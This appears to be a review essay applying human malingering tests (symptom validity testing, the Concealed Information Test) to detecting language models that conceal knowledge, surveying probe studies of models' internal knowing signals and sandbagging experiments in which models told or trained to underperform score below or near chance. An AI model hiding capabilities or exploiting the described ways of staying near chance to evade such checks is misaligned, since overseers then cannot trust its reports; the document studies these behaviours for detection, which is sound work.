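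Symptom validity testing checks whether an individual is feigning by looking for more wrong answers than guessing would produce. Clinicians first used it to check claims of hearing problems, and later claims of amnesia. The examiner writes two-choice questions about a crime the person claims not to remember, with answers that would seem equally plausible to anyone who wasn't there. A person who remembers nothing has to guess and should get about half of them right. A person who does much worse must know enough to avoid the right answers.

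If someone guesses on n two-choice questions, the chance of getting exactly k right is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of n. An even lower score would have been more suspicious to the examiner, so the relevant figure is the chance of getting k or fewer right.

For the 15 simulators, Schacter gives a probability of .042 and calls the result significant, but this is the chance of exactly four correct answers (1,365/32,768). The chance of four or fewer is 1,941/32,768, or about .059, just above the usual 5% threshold. The later experiments give stronger evidence. In each group of 12 simulators, only one or two chose the right answer to any question. The chance of one or fewer correct answers is .003, and the chance of two or fewer is .019.

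These group results show that some of the simulators were avoiding the right answer, but not which ones, since a person who gets one question wrong may just have been unlucky. To test an individual, the examiner needs many questions.

Jelicic describes such a case, in which a 29-year-old man, called Randy in the article, arrived at his parents' house covered in blood. Police found his girlfriend stabbed to death, and he told them he had no memory of it. Forensic scientists reconstructed the stabbing from the wounds and blood spatter, and nobody gave the details to Randy or his lawyer. The test initially had 25 questions, including whether the victim had one stab wound in the chest and two in the neck, or the other way round. Ten forensic psychologists picked the more plausible answer to each question. Their choices showed that five questions gave away the answer, so those were removed, and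 Randy got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

Someone guessing would get 14 or more out of 20 wrong with a probability of about .058, and 15 or more wrong with a probability of about .021. Jelicic mistakenly infers from the .058 that there was less than a 6% chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine. The court needed to know the chance that the amnesia was genuine given the bad score, but .058 is the chance of such a bad score if the amnesia was genuine.

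To get from one to the other, we also need to know how common genuine amnesia is among suspects like Randy, and how often people who are pretending score this badly. Schacter describes a study by Brandt, Rubinsky and Lasson in which ten students pretended to have amnesia, and only three scored significantly below chance. So suppose that 30% of pretenders would get 14 or more wrong, and that 100 suspects take the test.

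| Suspects with genuine amnesia | Genuine cases with 14 or more wrong | Pretenders with 14 or more wrong | Chance that a low scorer's amnesia is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 24 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.9 | 15 | 16% |
| 80 | 4.6 | 6 | 43% |

The same score can therefore fit very different conclusions. In Randy's case, other evidence also raised doubts. He hadn't been drinking or taking drugs, he reported no fragments of memory, and he scored 32 on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms, where 17 is enough to suggest feigning. The court didn't believe him and sentenced him to 12 years in prison. The decision may well have been right, but it was based on this other evidence as well as the 14 wrong answers.

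Even the .058 is a little optimistic, because it is calculated as if a person with no memory would choose right and wrong answers equally often. If the wrong answers were slightly more tempting, so that such a person chose them 55% of the time, the chance of getting 14 or more wrong would be .13. A panel of ten psychologists is too small to rule out a bias of that size.

Scores near 50% are harder to interpret. In the study by Brandt and colleagues, the pretenders scored at chance as a group, while patients with real memory disorders did better than chance. A suspect who gets half the questions right may be guessing or mixing right and wrong answers on purpose. A high score isn't conclusive either, because the suspect can say the details came from the news or a lawyer.

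It can also be unclear what a low score is evidence of. L.G., a defendant in a homicide case, claimed amnesia for the crime and scored significantly below chance on a memory test for a word list. Schacter suggests that L.G. may have feigned forgetting both the crime and the words, or may have really forgotten the crime and exaggerated on the word test in the hope of being believed.

### The Concealed Information Test

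Symptom validity testing works only if the person chooses the wrong answers too often. Someone who conceals more skilfully, or who says nothing, won't produce that pattern. The Concealed Information Test, which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959 as the Guilty Knowledge Test, relies instead on an involuntary reaction to the right answer.

Suppose a burglar has stolen a silver clock. The examiner asks, "Was the stolen item a camera? A vase? A clock? A ring? A laptop?" while measuring how well the suspect's skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweating. For an innocent person, all five items are much the same. The burglar recognises the clock and should react to it more strongly. The examiner repeats this with other details of the crime and checks whether the suspect keeps reacting most strongly to the true ones.

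This design limits false accusations. If an innocent person's reactions are random, the strongest one has a one in five chance of falling on the true detail. With six such questions, the chance of this happening at least four times is about 1.7%, and the chance of at least five is 0.16%. An examiner can therefore make false alarms as rare as necessary by requiring more matches or adding questions, but will then miss more guilty people.

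Lykken's test detects recognition rather than lying. It relies on the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or personally significant, such as one's own name. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad report in *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* that this reaction appears even in people who have no particular motive to hide anything and who don't answer aloud. The usual polygraph examination instead compares reactions to questions like "Did you do it?" with reactions to questions about other misdeeds, and an innocent person may well find the first kind more alarming.

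Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's 2003 meta-analysis combined 169 conditions from 80 laboratory studies of skin conductance. The mean scores of informed and uninformed people differed by an average of 1.55 standard deviations. The average difference was 2.09 in studies where people committed a mock crime, and 3.12 in the ten studies that came closest to ideal conditions. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.86, 0.93 and 0.99.

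*Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* gives the meta-analysis's average hit rate as 83% and its false-alarm rate as 4%. Under the same assumption, rates that good would need an effect size of about 2.7, so they probably come from the more favourable studies. In earlier reviews, the test correctly classified 76 to 86% of guilty participants and 83 to 99% of innocent ones.

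Meijer, Klein Selle and colleagues later compared several measures in *Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test*. Skin conductance again had an effect size of 1.55, while changes in breathing (1.11) and heart rate (0.89) were less informative.

Their meta-analysis also covered a brain response called the P300, a rise in voltage at the scalp roughly 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. As Rissman and Murphy (2024) explain in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, examiners show the true detail occasionally among many irrelevant items, along with a few "target" items that everyone has to respond to by pressing a special button. The targets should produce a P300 in everybody, which confirms that the equipment is working. The person probably recognises the true detail if their response to it resembles their response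 to the targets, and probably doesn't if it is closer to their response to the irrelevant items.

A single response is too small to see against the rest of the brain's activity, so examiners average over many repetitions. They then repeatedly draw random subsets of the trials and count how often the true detail produces a bigger response than the irrelevant items. A common rule requires this in at least 90% of the subsets. Studies of the P300 have often classified more than 85% of people correctly, and occasionally all of them.

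Recognition can also slow people down. *A Model of the "Guilty Knowledge Effect"* (Seymour and Seifert, 1998) describes an experiment in which students learned six details to log into someone's email account and send a message. They then memorised a separate list of similar items, and had to press one key for items on that list and another for everything else. They were slower and less accurate at rejecting details of their own "crime" than details of a crime they knew nothing about. This difference correctly classified 90% of guilty cases and 100% of innocent ones.

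Seymour and Seifert suggest that people judge quickly whether an item is familiar but need longer to work out where they know it from. A crime detail seems familiar, so the person starts to press the key for the memorised list and then has to stop and switch. Their model predicts response times of about 600 milliseconds for an ordinary item and 968 for a crime detail when the person stops in time, close to the times measured in the experiment.

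All of these tests depend on the choice of decoys. A gun among kitchen utensils will stand out to anyone, so it has to appear among other weapons. The tests also require that innocent people don't know the answer. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) discusses a study in which people who knew the details of a mock theft but hadn't committed it were almost indistinguishable from the thieves. The test had correctly detected that they knew the details, but a witness, a journalist or someone who heard about the crime from a friend could know them too.

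A missing reaction is weaker evidence, since a guilty person may never have noticed the detail. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test are less affected by depth*, had 20 people commit a mock crime and tested them a week later. Skin reactions were larger for central details than for peripheral ones, and the P300 depended less on how deeply people had processed a detail. Real criminals may notice less because they are drunk, frightened or in the dark. Murphy and Rissman conclude that it would be extremely difficult to treat a negative result as proof that someone has no memory of an event.

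Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad knew of only two published field studies, and only Japan used the test extensively. A later experiment used memories from ordinary life. Twelve people wore a small camera for four hours and the next day saw words related to what they had done, such as "grocery store", mixed with other words of the same kind. The P300 distinguished them perfectly from 12 people who saw only irrelevant words, but with 24 participants the true error rate could easily be several percent. Uncooperative people can also weaken tests like these, and how much depends on the test's design and their training.

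Usually the examiner has to know the true answer to put it on the list. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, tried a version that might not require this. They told some of their 81 participants where a fictional terrorist attack would take place, then showed everyone a dot moving across a map. When the dot passed the target, the informed participants breathed less and their skin conductance rose, while the others showed no such change. An investigator who didn't know the target could, in principle, search for it by watching where the reactions occurred.

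### What brain decoding detects

When a person recognises the clock, the reaction might come from a stored record of having seen it or from a feeling that it is familiar. The two usually occur together, but a person can have one without the other when they have forgotten a real event or "remember" one that never happened. Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, tried to find out which one shows up in brain scans.

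Rissman and colleagues had sixteen people study about 200 faces. An hour later, the participants saw 400 faces, half of them new, while a scanner measured blood oxygen across the brain, which rises where neurons are active. For each face, they reported whether they thought it was old or new and how sure they were. They were right about 70% of the time, so they misjudged many faces of both kinds. The researchers trained a classifier, using a form of logistic regression, to distinguish kinds of trial by their patterns of brain activity. By comparing trials that differed only in the person's judgment, or only in whether the face was really old, they could test separately whether each could be detected from brain activity.

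| Trials compared | What differs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Old faces judged old, new faces judged new | Both judgment and history | 0.83 |
| Old faces judged old, old faces judged new | Judgment | 0.75 |
| New faces judged old, new faces judged new | Judgment | 0.70 |
| Old and new faces, all judged old with low confidence | History | 0.59 |
| Old and new faces, all judged new with low confidence | History | 0.51 |

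The classifier was fairly good at detecting whether a face felt familiar, but had little success at detecting whether the person had actually seen it. When a person had seen a face but thought it was new, the scan gave no usable sign that they had seen it.

The last two comparisons used only low-confidence answers, because people rarely made confident mistakes. This might have lowered their AUROCs, but when Rissman and colleagues restricted the judgment comparisons in the same way, the AUROCs were still 0.67 and 0.66. They also suggest that the AUROC of 0.59 may reflect small differences in how familiar the faces felt, in which case the scans may have contained no usable record of whether a person had seen a face before.

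A signal of felt familiarity could be enough to detect concealment, since a person who is hiding a memory still recognises what they are hiding. It would not help distinguish someone who has completely forgotten a face from someone who never saw it, and a false memory would produce much the same signal as a true one. But the participants were all reporting honestly, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on someone who was lying.

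A second experiment suggests that the signal also depends on what the person is trying to do. Seven new participants first judged whether each face was male or female, with no mention of memory, and later judged whether faces were old or new. Both tasks included faces they had seen before. The classifier distinguished old faces from new ones with an AUROC of 0.71 when participants were trying to remember, but only 0.56 when they were judging sex, which was not reliably better than chance. A classifier trained on the memory task and applied to the sex-judgment task scored 0.50.

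## The case that models register what they know before they answer

The Concealed Information Test usually requires the examiner to know the true answer. Once researchers have trained a probe, an overseer can use a pre-answer signal without knowing the answer, because the probe uses only the model's activations on the question. If those activations predict a correct answer but the model says "I don't know", the overseer has a discrepancy to explain.

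Suppose that when a model that isn't concealing anything says "I don't know", its internal signal of knowing is almost always low. A high signal before "I don't know" would then be evidence against the model's claim of ignorance, because real ignorance rarely produces one. Unlike a below-chance score, this evidence could come from a single question. It might also expose a model that conceals what it knows by mixing right and wrong answers so that its total looks like guessing.

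An internal signal can tell ignorance from concealment only if it reflects what the particular model knows, not just how easy the question is, and stays high while the model conceals that knowledge. Research began with the simpler question of whether a model can predict when it will answer correctly.

### Predicting whether a model knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which taught the model to predict about 0.67. They added an extra output to the model for this prediction and trained the whole model along with it, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

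Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted its success on new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.86. With no training on other tasks, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

P(IK) also changes with the text in the prompt. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. P(IK) therefore predicts whether the model can answer now, rather than whether its weights store the fact. It can even be high because a guess is likely to be right. If someone asks for a composite number (one that isn't prime) between 1 and 100, picking at random works about three times in four.

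Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict from an entity's name alone how well a model would answer questions about it. Their probe, KEEN, uses the activations at the end of a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon", averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. It predicts the share of questions about Napoleon that the model will answer correctly. Across six models, its scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. The probe was therefore picking up more than fame, at least as measured by page views. Scores were also lower for entities on which the models hedged more often, for example by saying "I don't know".

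KEEN gives one score per entity. The score might indicate that the model will get 55% of its facts about Napoleon right, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended. An overseer who wants to check a single "I don't know" needs a score for that question.

### A direction that predicts correct answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compute such a score with their probe's direction, which runs from the average activation for wrong answers to the average for correct ones. If w is that direction and m is the midpoint between the averages, a new activation h scores

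score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|,

where |w| is the length of w.

They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One was a Qwen model further trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. To choose the best layer in each model, they used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. Predictions from early layers were poor, and performance levelled off around the middle of the model. They then computed the direction from other TriviaQA questions and applied it, unchanged, to five other datasets.

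They compared the direction with two alternatives. One was a classifier that uses only the text of the question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model. It was trained on records of which TriviaQA questions the tested model got right, but not on that model's activations. The other was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

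| Questions | Direction in activations | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

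The text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models on TriviaQA, the dataset both were trained on. On the next four datasets, the direction beat both the text classifier and the models' stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where the model's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the direction.

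The direction computed from TriviaQA fails on mathematics only when the problems need several steps. It predicts success quite well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", but it is close to chance on GSM8K word problems, and more TriviaQA training data doesn't help. The activations do contain some information about success on word problems, because a different direction, computed from GSM8K itself, predicts it reasonably well. An overseer testing for dangerous skills would therefore probably need a different probe for each kind of task.

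"I don't know" replies support the argument more directly. The prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format, but some models still replied "I don't know" to some questions. Those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models answered incorrectly. The researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing the direction, which would lower the scores, but this doesn't by itself explain why they fell below the scores for other wrong answers. So under ordinary conditions, the signal tends to be low before a model says "I don't know".

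A high signal is less reliable. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which it got right. But one of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth it put in 1892 instead of 1882. If the model had said "I don't know" about Milne, an overseer who relied on the score would have suspected it of hiding a date it may never have stored correctly.

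### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use a signal like this by changing the activations and observing the replies.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, stand for something a person can name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they looked for features that were active on one group but not the other for all four kinds of entity.

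In the smaller Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, one feature was active on names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men*, and Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. The unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then asked 100 questions about unknown entities while adding the unknown-entity direction to the activations at the end of the name and of the prompt. The chat version of the smaller model refused almost all of them, saying that it lacked the information. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write in that direction, it refused far less often. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. Adding the unknown-entity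 direction made it refuse a question about a famous player. These additions were very large, roughly twice the size of the activations themselves, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The dictionary came from the base version of Gemma, before its developers trained it to refuse questions it can't answer. The same features control refusals in the chat version, so that training seems to have reused a form of recognition the model already had.

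The post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects this with a circuit that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model refuses by default. Features for the assistant's role in a conversation activate features for being unable to answer, and features for names in general activate a feature for unknown names. When the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress these and the model answers. The researchers could make the model act as if it knew things it didn't, or didn't know things it did, by changing the features directly.

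This circuit also explains some made-up answers. Recognising a name and recalling a fact about it are separate steps, so a familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the fact is missing, and the model then produces something plausible. Anthropic's researchers found evidence of this when the model attributed the wrong paper to a researcher whose name it recognised. They couldn't tell whether the circuit involves any deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a reasonable guess based on who the question is about. The forum post describes a similar separation in Gemma, which puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. Changing the entity features still had its usual effect despite the wrong fact.

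These results only partly support using the signal to detect concealment. They show that the signal can help cause "I don't know", so a mismatch between the two is unusual and worth explaining. But they also show that a model can refuse to answer a question about a famous player because something has activated its unknown-entity feature. If training to conceal also activated that feature, a probe's reading of it would match the false report. The probe could reveal the concealment only if the model recognised the name as usual and suppressed the answer later.

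Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict mistakes when the chat model does answer. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, read just before the reply, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about a fire whose cause was under investigation and on a report that someone's medical condition "was not disclosed". A feature that responds to both unknown and withheld information would be a poor way to tell ignorance from concealment.

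### Judgments that fall behind what the model knows

If a model's judgment about what it knows came directly from what it stores, teaching it new facts should update the judgment too. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this. They use "feeling of knowing" for a model's judgment about whether it can answer, and make no claim about experience. They ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

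J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each reply. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, J is 0.75.

J is closer to a self-report than to a probe, since it comes from the model's output. A model that conceals an answer could also give a low probability to "yes", so J is probably less useful for detecting concealment than a reading from the middle layers. But unlike such a reading, J shows whether the model can put its signal into words.

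To find where the judgment forms, Fu and colleagues garbled the subject of each question, then restored the original activations one layer at a time and checked when the yes/no judgment came back. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, restoring layers 20 and 21 had the most effect across six wordings of the judgment question. In Qwen models of other sizes, the peak was also about two thirds of the way through the network. Earlier work by other researchers had placed factual associations about one third of the way through. These locations are consistent with the judgment forming after the model has looked for the fact, but Fu and colleagues caution that they depend on the prompt and the intervention and don't prove that a separate mechanism exists.

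They then trained seven models on new facts and measured how well J predicted correct answers before and after. Finally, they trained the updated models to judge which questions they could now answer.

| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35%, 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
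| Qwen2.5-3B | 39%, 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53%, 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66%, 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68%, 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74%, 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly after learning the new facts, but in six of them the judgment got worse. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most accuracy and lost the most AUROC, which fell by 0.220 to almost chance. Training the judgment afterwards made it better than it was before the models learned the facts, and kept most of the new accuracy. But in a separate experiment with two older LLaMA-2 models, AUROC stayed at chance (0.500) however the researchers trained the judgment.

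Although nobody had trained Qwen2.5-3B to hide anything, its judgment was "no" for 68% of the questions it answered correctly before the update, and for 86% afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal but claimed ignorance when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" After training to make its judgments match its answers, it named lignite both times. A model can therefore falsely deny knowledge because training never matched its judgments to its answers.

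Fu and colleagues also developed a way to train the judgment alongside the facts. They save several versions of the model as it learns and train the judgment on all of them, so the same question can be labelled "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one. Memorising which questions are easy is therefore not enough. The judgment still needs retraining when the model changes again. Over three rounds of new facts, a judgment trained only in the first round fell from an AUROC of 0.798 to 0.754, while one retrained each time stayed near 0.80. By the third round, the older judgment was "yes" for 75% of the questions the model got wrong, up from 46% in the first. An overseer who trained a probe on one version of a model might have the same problem after the next update.

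Fu and colleagues also help explain why word problems are hard to predict. On 440 mathematics problems, J had an AUROC of 0.60 when the model had seen only the question, 0.74 when it also had three quarters of its own working, and 0.91 when it had all of it. When an answer depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet, there may be little signal to read at the end of the question.

### Does the signal read memory or guess from clues?

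Koriat argued that the human feeling of knowing relies on clues that usually go with knowing. A model's signal might likewise reflect how familiar the name in the question is, or how easy questions of that kind tend to be. If so, the signal could be high even when the model doesn't know the fact.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think their comparison with the text classifier is evidence against this. The classifier did well on trivia but much worse on new topics, while the direction carried over to them, so they conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that isn't in the question's text. But the activations could also represent how difficult or obscure a question is, and do so more consistently across topics than another company's summary of the text. A better test is whether a model predicts its own errors more accurately than it predicts another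 model's.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident about the questions only it could answer than about those only the other could, but the difference was only about 0.06.

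They also trained each model to predict the other's success. On A's answers, starting from either model gave an AUROC of 0.86. On B's answers, starting from B gave 0.87 and starting from A gave 0.85. Most of what P(IK) picks up is therefore common to both models, and is presumably the difficulty of the questions. In the unpublished 1983 study, question difficulty was also a better predictor than people's own feeling of knowing.

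Familiarity with the entity can't be the whole explanation either. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on single facts, such as a film's director or release year. For about half of the entities (1,865 of 3,669), the model knew some facts but not others, so a probe that used only the name would often be wrong. The paper's probe still separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.90. The probe may have partly learned that some kinds of fact are easier than others, but that is still information beyond the name.

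That 0.90 is somewhat inflated by how Tamoyan and colleagues define the two groups. They count a fact as known if the tokens of the right answer are mostly among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if they are mostly in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. This leaves out many of the difficult cases in between. A fact can also count as known when the model ranks the right answer 400th and would almost never say it. A high score on this probe followed by "I don't know" could therefore easily be an honest failure to produce the answer.

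KEEN's fine-tuning experiments come closest to testing stored knowledge directly. Gottesman and Geva trained a Llama 2 model on paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, its accuracy on questions about that entity rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed.

To find out why, the researchers chose 85 of these other entities for which average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the KEEN score had stayed about the same. They copied the activations at the entity's name from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, which brought accuracy back to within 0.01 of its original level. The model still had the information, but its later layers had been keeping it from reaching the answers.

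This supports the view that the signal follows what a model stores, even when the model can't produce it. But the signal could instead follow how familiar a name is. The 85 names were as familiar after the training as before, so the score from a probe that measured only familiarity would also have stayed constant. The paragraphs about the 20 target entities taught the model facts about them but also made their names more familiar. To separate knowledge from familiarity, researchers would have to train a model on text that mentions a name many times without giving any facts about its owner, then check whether the score rises. Schwartz and Metcalfe did something similar with people by showing them the cue words beforehand.

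Fu and colleagues tested the influence of clues more directly, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a trained judgment. They collected 1,149 trivia questions that the model got wrong all 16 times it was asked. J averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied and 0.81 when they nearly all agreed, although only 31 questions were in the second group. A model with a firm misconception therefore looks much like one that knows the answer, as Koriat's students did on misleading questions.

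In another experiment, they put short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, leaving out any that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest J and the lowest accuracy. Unrelated words cut J by more than two thirds but left accuracy about the same. If the judgment came directly from stored knowledge, neither should have happened. Fu and colleagues didn't run the same tests on the model before judgment training, so they can't say whether the training created this sensitivity to clues or the model already had it.

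Probes may be less easily disturbed. When Tamoyan and colleagues put an unrelated sentence before each statement, their probe's accuracy fell only from 82% to 79%. Adding other facts about the same entity lowered it to 65%, perhaps because those facts made the entity more familiar to the model, whether or not it knew the fact in question.

Together, the experiments suggest that the signal is mostly an estimate of how likely the model is to succeed, based on clues such as familiarity and difficulty, and that a smaller part depends on what the particular model knows. This estimate can still be useful evidence, but it is weakest when the subject is well known and the model lacks an obscure detail about it. An honest "I don't know" would also look most suspicious in those cases.

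These experiments measured models that were trying to answer, or that refused because of ordinary training or a researcher's intervention. None tested a model that was concealing an answer. An instruction to conceal could itself change the signal, because the model would read it before the signal is measured, and Fu and colleagues found that even a few irrelevant words can change J a great deal. The closest case to concealment is the damaged Llama 2 model, which held information that its later layers kept out of its answers. Its KEEN scores stayed high, as they should for a model that conceals, if the argument is right. But the later layers blocked the information as a side effect of training on other subjects, and an overseer who saw only the scores and the wrong answers could not have distinguished this from concealment.

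## The case that recognition of the right answer exposes concealment

If a model's activations single out Oasis from a list of four bands but the model replies "Blur", an overseer has a reason to suspect concealment. The overseer can also see which answer the model may be withholding, which a pre-answer signal does not show.

If none of the four names stood out in the model's activations, that would support a claim of ignorance, as in the Concealed Information Test. But many overseers can't read activations, so the first question is whether the simpler test for feigned amnesia, which looks for scores below chance, works on models.

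### Do underperforming models score below chance?

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Jon-Paul Cacioli gave three small models 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Cacioli told the models to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. With this many questions, a score of about 6% would have been strong evidence that a model was avoiding the right answers.

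None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama-3-8B on law. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before to most questions. Llama followed it, but mainly by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing option E for 32% of the questions and F for 26%. On physics questions where the right answer was E, Llama's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points after Cacioli told it to do badly.

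*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) rotated the options of 2,000 questions to check whether tempting wrong answers at E and F explained Llama's choices. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions before the rotation and 50% after it. With the options rotated, it got 72% right when the answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall under honest instructions. But position didn't fully determine its answers. Llama kept the same letter on only 37% of questions, and Cacioli had required more than 50% to confirm a positional rule.

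The 4% score also shows how a below-chance result could mislead. If the right answers had been mostly at A, the model would have scored far below chance mainly because it was avoiding that letter. A low score can show that a model is avoiding right answers only if those answers are spread evenly over the positions.

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. When Cacioli asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen scored between 2 and 12% and Phi between 3 and 8%, so both could avoid right answers when the task was clear. But in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli gave two Llama models a more elaborate instruction to identify the most likely answer and then choose a different one. One chose option I for 99.9% of the questions and the other for 87.4%. Both also chose I when the prompt contained no question.

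Other researchers have found scores below chance. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) told three models of similar size to give a wrong answer, and also trained versions of them to underperform. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested larger models with prompts that told them to underperform and gave them an incentive to.

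| Models | How researchers made them underperform | Score from guessing | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | Told them to "deliberately underperform" | 10% | 16–62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini | Asked for the least likely answer | 10% | 2–12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Told them to give a wrong answer | 25% | 2%, 7%, 14% |
| The same three, 15 versions | Trained them on wrong answers | 25% | 0–4% |
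| The same three, 15 versions | Rewarded wrong answers | 25% | 0–27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Told it to underperform | 25% | 7–17% |
| Mistral-24B | Told it to underperform | 25% | 17–25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Told it to underperform | 25% | 18–30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Told it to underperform | 25% | 47–49% |

The models that Tan and colleagues rewarded for wrong answers show why a model might stay near chance. Ten of the 15 ended up giving the same letter to every question. On a four-option test, a model that does this is wrong about three quarters of the time, so it earns most of the reward without working out the answer.

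A model can also score near chance while concealing a lot of knowledge. When Niyigaba and colleagues told Mistral-24B to underperform, it scored 24% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Its score rose to 53% when they switched off a small share of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave a score of 22%. The below-chance test would have missed this model, so a score near chance is not good evidence of ignorance. A score well below chance is still good evidence of concealment, at least when the right answers are evenly spread.

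### How Dingeto's test works

Dingeto's four-step test, published in September 2026, looks for the right answer in the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on how the model chooses its wrong answers.

1. List the possible answers beneath the question and read the activations at the last token of each option.
2. On questions the model answers correctly under honest conditions, average the difference between the right option's activation and the mean of the wrong ones. This gives the recognition direction, w.
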